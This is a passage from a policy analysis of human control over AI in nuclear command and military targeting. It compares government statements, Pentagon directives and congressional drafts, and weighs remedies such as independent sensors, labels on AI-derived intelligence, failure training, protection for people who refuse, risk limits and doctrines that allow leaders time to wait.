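In the defence act for fiscal 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), the U.S. Congress addressed a different stage, after the president has decided to use nuclear weapons. The act makes it American policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out that decision. Congress also said that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. It asked for care over security but did not require a human in early warning or planning.

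The table relies on the Arms Control Association for the wording of the statements by India and Russia and the latest American one.

| Statement | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Executing the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control of all critical actions | Implied | Human control of all critical actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all critical actions | The president decides | A human in the loop for all critical actions |
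| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Not covered | The president decides | "Positive human actions" |
| India, February 2026 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop | The president decides | A human in the loop |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" | Unclear |

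In its May 2026 statement, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. The wording in the 2022 review was "for all actions critical to informing and executing" them. The Arms Control Association treats the new statement as a repetition of the 2022 policy, but a single officer who read out the software's assessment to the president might satisfy the new wording. The change may just be loose drafting.

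Even the 2022 wording is hard to apply, because nobody has said which actions are "critical". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the United States already uses older, rule-based AI to combine warning data from several command centres. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of STRATCOM, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data. The quoted remark doesn't specify whether the data includes missile warnings. If it does, either the government doesn't regard using AI to interpret those warnings as critical, or it has human control over that work that it hasn't described.

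In the same 2022 paper, the three Western governments also promised to keep procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". This promise gets much less attention than the one about human involvement, but it is closer to meaningful human control, because leaders need time, among other things, to be able to refuse. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the option of launch on warning, which leaves a president only a few minutes to decide.

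### Why the terms remain undefined

Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 that it considers human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI and that the person who decides to use force is responsible. But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law has no clear definition of it. It raised the same objection to "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability".

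Russia has a point, since Western legal scholars have also called the concept vague, but its objection would be more persuasive if it had proposed a clearer test. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some analysts think Russia is reluctant because it wants a strategic advantage. It also quotes the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, who said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He was assessing today's technology and could change his view without breaking any commitment.

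Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and wants every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. China's white paper of November 2025 says that humans must take "ultimate responsibility", which makes them answerable but doesn't specify what they must be able to do. The Arms Control Association's list of commitments, last reviewed in July 2026, includes none from Israel or North Korea.

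Governments don't agree on what nuclear command and control includes. Su and colleagues explain that in China the term refers mainly to the software of command systems, while the American definition extends to the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A joint promise to keep AI out of "nuclear command and control" could therefore cover early-warning satellites in the United States but not in China. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

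Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the promise for another reason. Su and colleagues report that officials from these governments have worried in private meetings that praising human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States left the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it was seeking other countries' support. The officials' concern is reasonable, since a strike that a well-informed president had weighed for a week would meet every test of human control and could still kill millions of people.

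### American rules for conventional weapons

The United States sets a lower standard for conventional weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Defenders of this wording argue that "human in the loop" wrongly suggests that someone steers a weapon all the way to impact, which is rarely possible. But "appropriate" has no clear definition either, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that officials can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The directive covers weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to software such as Maven that only recommends targets.

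American policy moved further towards automation in 2026. In January Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of it. In April the military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the new doctrine's description of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, so the military is considering a move to a human on the loop. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI, but suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which again leaves unclear which decisions are critical.

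In June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have released a new version by early December. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

Some members of Congress want firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop AI-enabled weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses. For nuclear weapons, it would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation".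 The committee did not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so the draft would not cover much of the advice behind a launch decision.

Liang thought in the summer that the draft's prospects were uncertain, partly because the House version deferred more to the Pentagon. They may improve if Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate text, becomes chair of the committee. He is in line to do so in January 2027 after the Democrats won the Senate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

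Governments also have to carry out the rules they write. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office teaching those principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

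### What each remedy could restore

To control a strike, a person needs time, independent information and the authority to refuse, and the consequences of refusing must be tolerable. Most proposed remedies would restore only one or two of these conditions. A remedy's value also depends on whether the machine is warning of missiles already in flight or predicting an attack that hasn't begun.

| Remedy | Condition it restores | After a missile warning | Before a pre-emptive strike |
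| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors and analysts separate from the AI | Independent information | Very useful | Useful for checking facts, much less for intentions |
| Labels on AI-written intelligence | Independent information, by showing where it is missing | Little time to act on them | Useful |
| Training with deliberate failures | The ability to use independent information | Useful for warning crews | Little realistic material to practise on |
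| Protection for people who refuse | Authority and a tolerable cost | Useful for warning officers, not for the president | Useful for analysts and officers |
| Numerical limit on accidental launch | None directly | May reveal weak safeguards | Nobody can calculate the risk |
| Forces and doctrine that allow waiting | Time and a tolerable cost | Very useful | Reduces the reasons to strike first |

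### Separate sensors and analysts

The best evidence for letting some information reach people without passing through the AI comes from 1979 and 1980, when officers who could check the sensors directly rejected false alarms within minutes. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI's conclusions against independent sources, and that warning systems still work if the AI fails. He also suggests running several models trained on different data. This would help if one model had learned from bad examples, but it is a poor substitute for a separate sensor, because models that all receive the same simulated attack may all report it as real.

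Separate analysts are the nearest equivalent for judging what an enemy intends. One team could work from the original intercepts and photographs and commit to an answer before seeing the AI's assessment. It might catch a misread cargo manifest or an old photograph. It would be much less likely to discover whether a frightened government was about to attack, because neither the team nor the AI would have direct evidence of that.

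Separation requires more money and staff, and it loses some of the benefit of combining faint signals from many sources. It can also make a missed attack more likely. In the earlier worked example, each sensor detected 99 per cent of attacks. If a response required both to agree, the system would miss about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. If an enemy jammed the radars so that they detected only 80 per cent, the system would miss about 21 per cent. A sensible rule would therefore take account of whether the second sensor was working normally, and would not treat a damaged radar's failure to detect an attack as evidence that there was none.

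People who check a machine's work also have to stay good at doing that work themselves. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that people would lose these skills as they came to rely on machines, and the Senate committee wants the Pentagon to study the same danger. Workshop participants also saw a reason to act soon, because much of the American nuclear command system is too old to take AI immediately and engineers could still design separate channels into its replacement. Adding them later would probably cost more.

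### Labels on AI-written intelligence

A label on machine-derived information alerts readers that a check may be missing, although it does not restore any information. The main evidence that labels matter is the false report about a Chinese ship, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence because they did not know that AI had helped to write it. The Federation of American Scientists comes close to proposing labels when it recommends distinguishing human from machine-derived inputs as the government modernises nuclear command. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also proposes that military systems keep decision logs that auditors can examine.

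It would be more useful to mark each claim that came from a model, and link it to the intercept or image behind it, than to label the whole report "AI-assisted". The mark would have to stay with the claim when another analyst summarised the report, because doubtful claims usually reach senior officials through summaries. A label that said only "AI-assisted" would soon become useless. If analysts use AI for nearly everything, nearly every report will carry the label, including those in which the software only corrected the spelling.

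This remedy is cheap compared with new sensors, though tracing claims takes analysts' time. A more serious drawback is that readers may reject sound intelligence. The Israeli soldiers who distrusted an algorithm's targeting advice might well distrust a labelled report too. A link to the original evidence reduces this danger because a sceptical reader can check the evidence instead of guessing.

### Training with deliberate failures

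Training affects whether people use the information they have. The experiments with simulated failures suggest that training can make people check a machine more carefully, although some participants may only have learned to distrust it. For nuclear systems, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* recommends tests in conditions close to real use, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends simulating attacks on the AI to see how the software and its operators respond.

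These are mainly tests of a system before the government adopts it, but crews could train in the same way. As in air defence, the exercises would have to mix false alarms with real attacks, so that a crew could not pass by always doubting the machine.

Simulating realistic failures is dangerous because test data can reach the live system, as it did at NORAD in 1979 and 1980. Instructors would therefore need equipment with no connection to the real warning network, which would make the exercise somewhat less realistic. For conventional targeting, they could insert known mistakes into a working queue, but someone would have to be certain to remove them before a pilot received the order.

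Presidents and their advisers would have to take part in the training too. If only the crews trained, the leader would never have seen the software fail, and the leader has the fewest ways to notice when it does.

### Protection for people who refuse

Amoroso and colleagues recommend a clear division of responsibility, set out in a treaty or, failing that, in military manuals. Such rules might reduce an operator's fear of being blamed for overriding a machine's recommendation.

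Besides punishment, performance measures can discourage people from rejecting a machine's recommendations. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous Israeli source who told +972 Magazine that reviewers in Gaza were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Output had reportedly risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. If that account is right, a promise not to punish refusals would have changed little, because an analyst who rejected many targets would still have looked unproductive. For such a promise to work, commanders would also have to stop judging analysts by how many targets they approve.

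They would also have to review approvals as carefully as refusals, since holding people accountable for overall accuracy reduced errors among students in the flight simulator, though not significantly among professional pilots. A good rule might protect anyone who recorded what they had checked and why they still doubted the recommendation, even if the recommendation later proved correct. It would not protect an officer who ignored a radar contact without investigating it.

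The drawback is that some people will use this protection to dismiss a true warning. That may be acceptable for an analyst or a warning officer, whose doubts other people can examine. Governments are much less likely to accept it for missile crews, because deterrence depends on the crews carrying out a valid order. No rule can protect a president from the main risk of refusing, which is the destruction that incoming warheads might cause.

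Protection is of little use to someone without the authority to stop anything. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints whenever a conflict is about to escalate past a set threshold. They also say that high-risk situations need deeper human involvement and that urgent ones can allow the machine more autonomy. A missile warning is both high-risk and urgent, so a government would have to decide in advance which principle takes priority. If it chose urgency, it would remove the checkpoint in the case where people most want one.

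### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose judging a command system by its results instead of by whether it has a human in the loop. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in 10 million a year. The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Engineers estimate whether a design meets it by working through the sequences of failures that could cause such a release.

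The same method could estimate the risk of an accidental launch after an AI reports a threat that does not exist. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in ten years, that automatic checks miss one such error in 1,000, that operators miss one in 100 of the remainder, and that leaders would launch in response to one in ten of the errors that reach them. Multiplying these figures gives one accidental launch in 10 million years, exactly the proposed limit. But if the operators have come to trust the AI and miss half of the errors, the risk is 50 times as high. Both cases would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the calculation also accounts for how often the humans catch errors.

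The figures for human error are the hardest to obtain, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods are weak at assessing human and organisational failures. Experience can't settle the matter either, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below the limit would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Barrett and colleagues' average estimates of the chance of a mistaken launch, 1 to 2 per cent a year, were at least 100,000 times the limit. With so much uncertainty, a government could probably choose assumptions that put its estimated risk below the limit.

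The limit also covers only one kind of error. A state could meet it by ignoring every warning, so the state would also need a limit on missed attacks. The first limit doesn't directly restore any of the four conditions, though officials might learn from it which one was missing.

The method is more useful for comparisons. Engineers could estimate the risk with and without a proposed AI system, using the same assumptions about people, and reject the system if it raised the risk across the full range of plausible figures. The Federation of American Scientists found in 2025 that the United States had no agreed measures for judging such proposals. Saltini and Pan think the exercise would be worthwhile even if it failed, because governments would learn how little a promise of human control guarantees.

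### Forces and doctrine that allow a leader to wait

A country that can retaliate after an attack may not need to decide within a few minutes whether to strike, whereas most other remedies help a leader use those minutes better. Such a country also loses less by waiting, so an attack would have to be more likely before a strike was justified. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop noted that governments can create decision time in several ways, some possibly less risky than adding AI. The obvious candidate is a doctrine of not firing until warheads have landed, backed by submarines and by command posts that can survive an attack.

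The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical, but it depends less on human psychology than the evidence for the other remedies. A president who doesn't plan to launch on warning can misjudge a warning without starting a war. In Barrett and colleagues' model, keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coasts also lowered the estimated risk, because it gave staff more time to work out what caused an alarm.

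Waiting has large drawbacks. A country that waits may lose its silo-based missiles, and it has to pay for forces and communications that can survive an attack. It also needs a successor who can give the order if the president is dead. Submarines may not stay hidden forever. Su and colleagues describe a test in December 2023 in which Australia, Britain and the United States used AI on sonar data to help track Chinese submarines, and report that China is allegedly building an "Underwater Great Wall" of uncrewed vehicles. They suggest agreements on dangerous military behaviour, modelled on the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea. Keeping anti-submarine forces away from missile submarines would preserve both sides' time to think.

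Governments seem to be moving in the other direction. Su and colleagues find that states with launch-on-warning postures are holding to them more firmly, and that fear of falling behind in AI could push others to adopt them.

### Does waiting weaken deterrence?

Supporters of prompt launch argue that an enemy who expects hesitation may try to exploit it. If a quick strike could destroy most of a country's missiles and kill its leaders before they decided how to respond, taking time to run separate checks and weigh doubts would make that strike more attractive. On this view, launch on warning prevents wars because the enemy knows its warheads would hit empty silos.

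How persuasive this is depends on how much of a country's arsenal would survive a first strike. An enemy gains little from a president's hesitation if that president's submarines can still destroy its cities the next day. A country with a few missiles at known sites has much more to fear from delay. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel weaker to accept more risk from AI in return for speed, and those states would probably reject any remedy that slowed them down. Helping them make their forces harder to destroy might do more to preserve human control than asking them for another promise, though their rivals would be unlikely to welcome it.

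Even a well-protected country might lose some bargaining power by waiting. British members of Parliament were somewhat less willing to defy a nuclear threat when a computer controlled it, so visible hesitation may make threats less effective. But a country known to wait gives its rivals less reason to fear a mistaken launch, and so to fire first in a crisis. For the United States, whose submarines could retaliate after an attack, the gain in safety from waiting looks larger than the loss in deterrence. That judgement would change if AI made the submarines easy to find.

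The argument for speed is stronger in conventional war. A ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, and a delay of a few minutes may let a mobile launcher escape. Checks that are clearly worth the delay before a nuclear launch, or before an attack on a building that has stood for decades, could get people killed in air defence.

### Promises that nobody can check

Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify that another state keeps humans in control. Satellite photographs of silos can't show whether an officer reads the raw data before approving an assessment. A state could change its software the day after inspectors examined it, and no nuclear power would willingly reveal how its command system works. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that states would therefore assume the worst, for example that a rival had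 connected automatic launch to its early-warning system.

Saltini and Pan's own proposal has the same problem. They prefer a numerical goal partly because detailed rules about AI are hard to verify, but a rival would need to know secret false-alarm rates and launch procedures to check whether the goal was being met. Forces are easier to monitor than software or probabilities, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in early 2026.

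Su and colleagues suggest more modest steps. States could agree on which uses of AI they find destabilising, review their own systems for failures and develop common methods of assessing the risks. They compare this with earlier cooperation on the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These steps could help a government that wanted to keep its promise but didn't know how, though they wouldn't expose one that was lying. Within a country, auditors and legislators can demand evidence that foreign inspectors would never get, as the Government Accountability Office did with its ten projects.

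Verification also matters less here than in most arms control. Russia may gain an advantage if it secretly keeps a weapon that the United States gives up. But separating its sensors, labelling its intelligence and training its crews on false alarms would make the United States less likely to start a war by mistake whatever Russia does, although it would still be exposed to Russian mistakes. The United States can't check whether a Russian officer has the time or the evidence to doubt an alarm. It can, however, reduce false alarms by announcing its own rocket launches, and give the officer longer to examine them by keeping its missile submarines further from Russian coasts.
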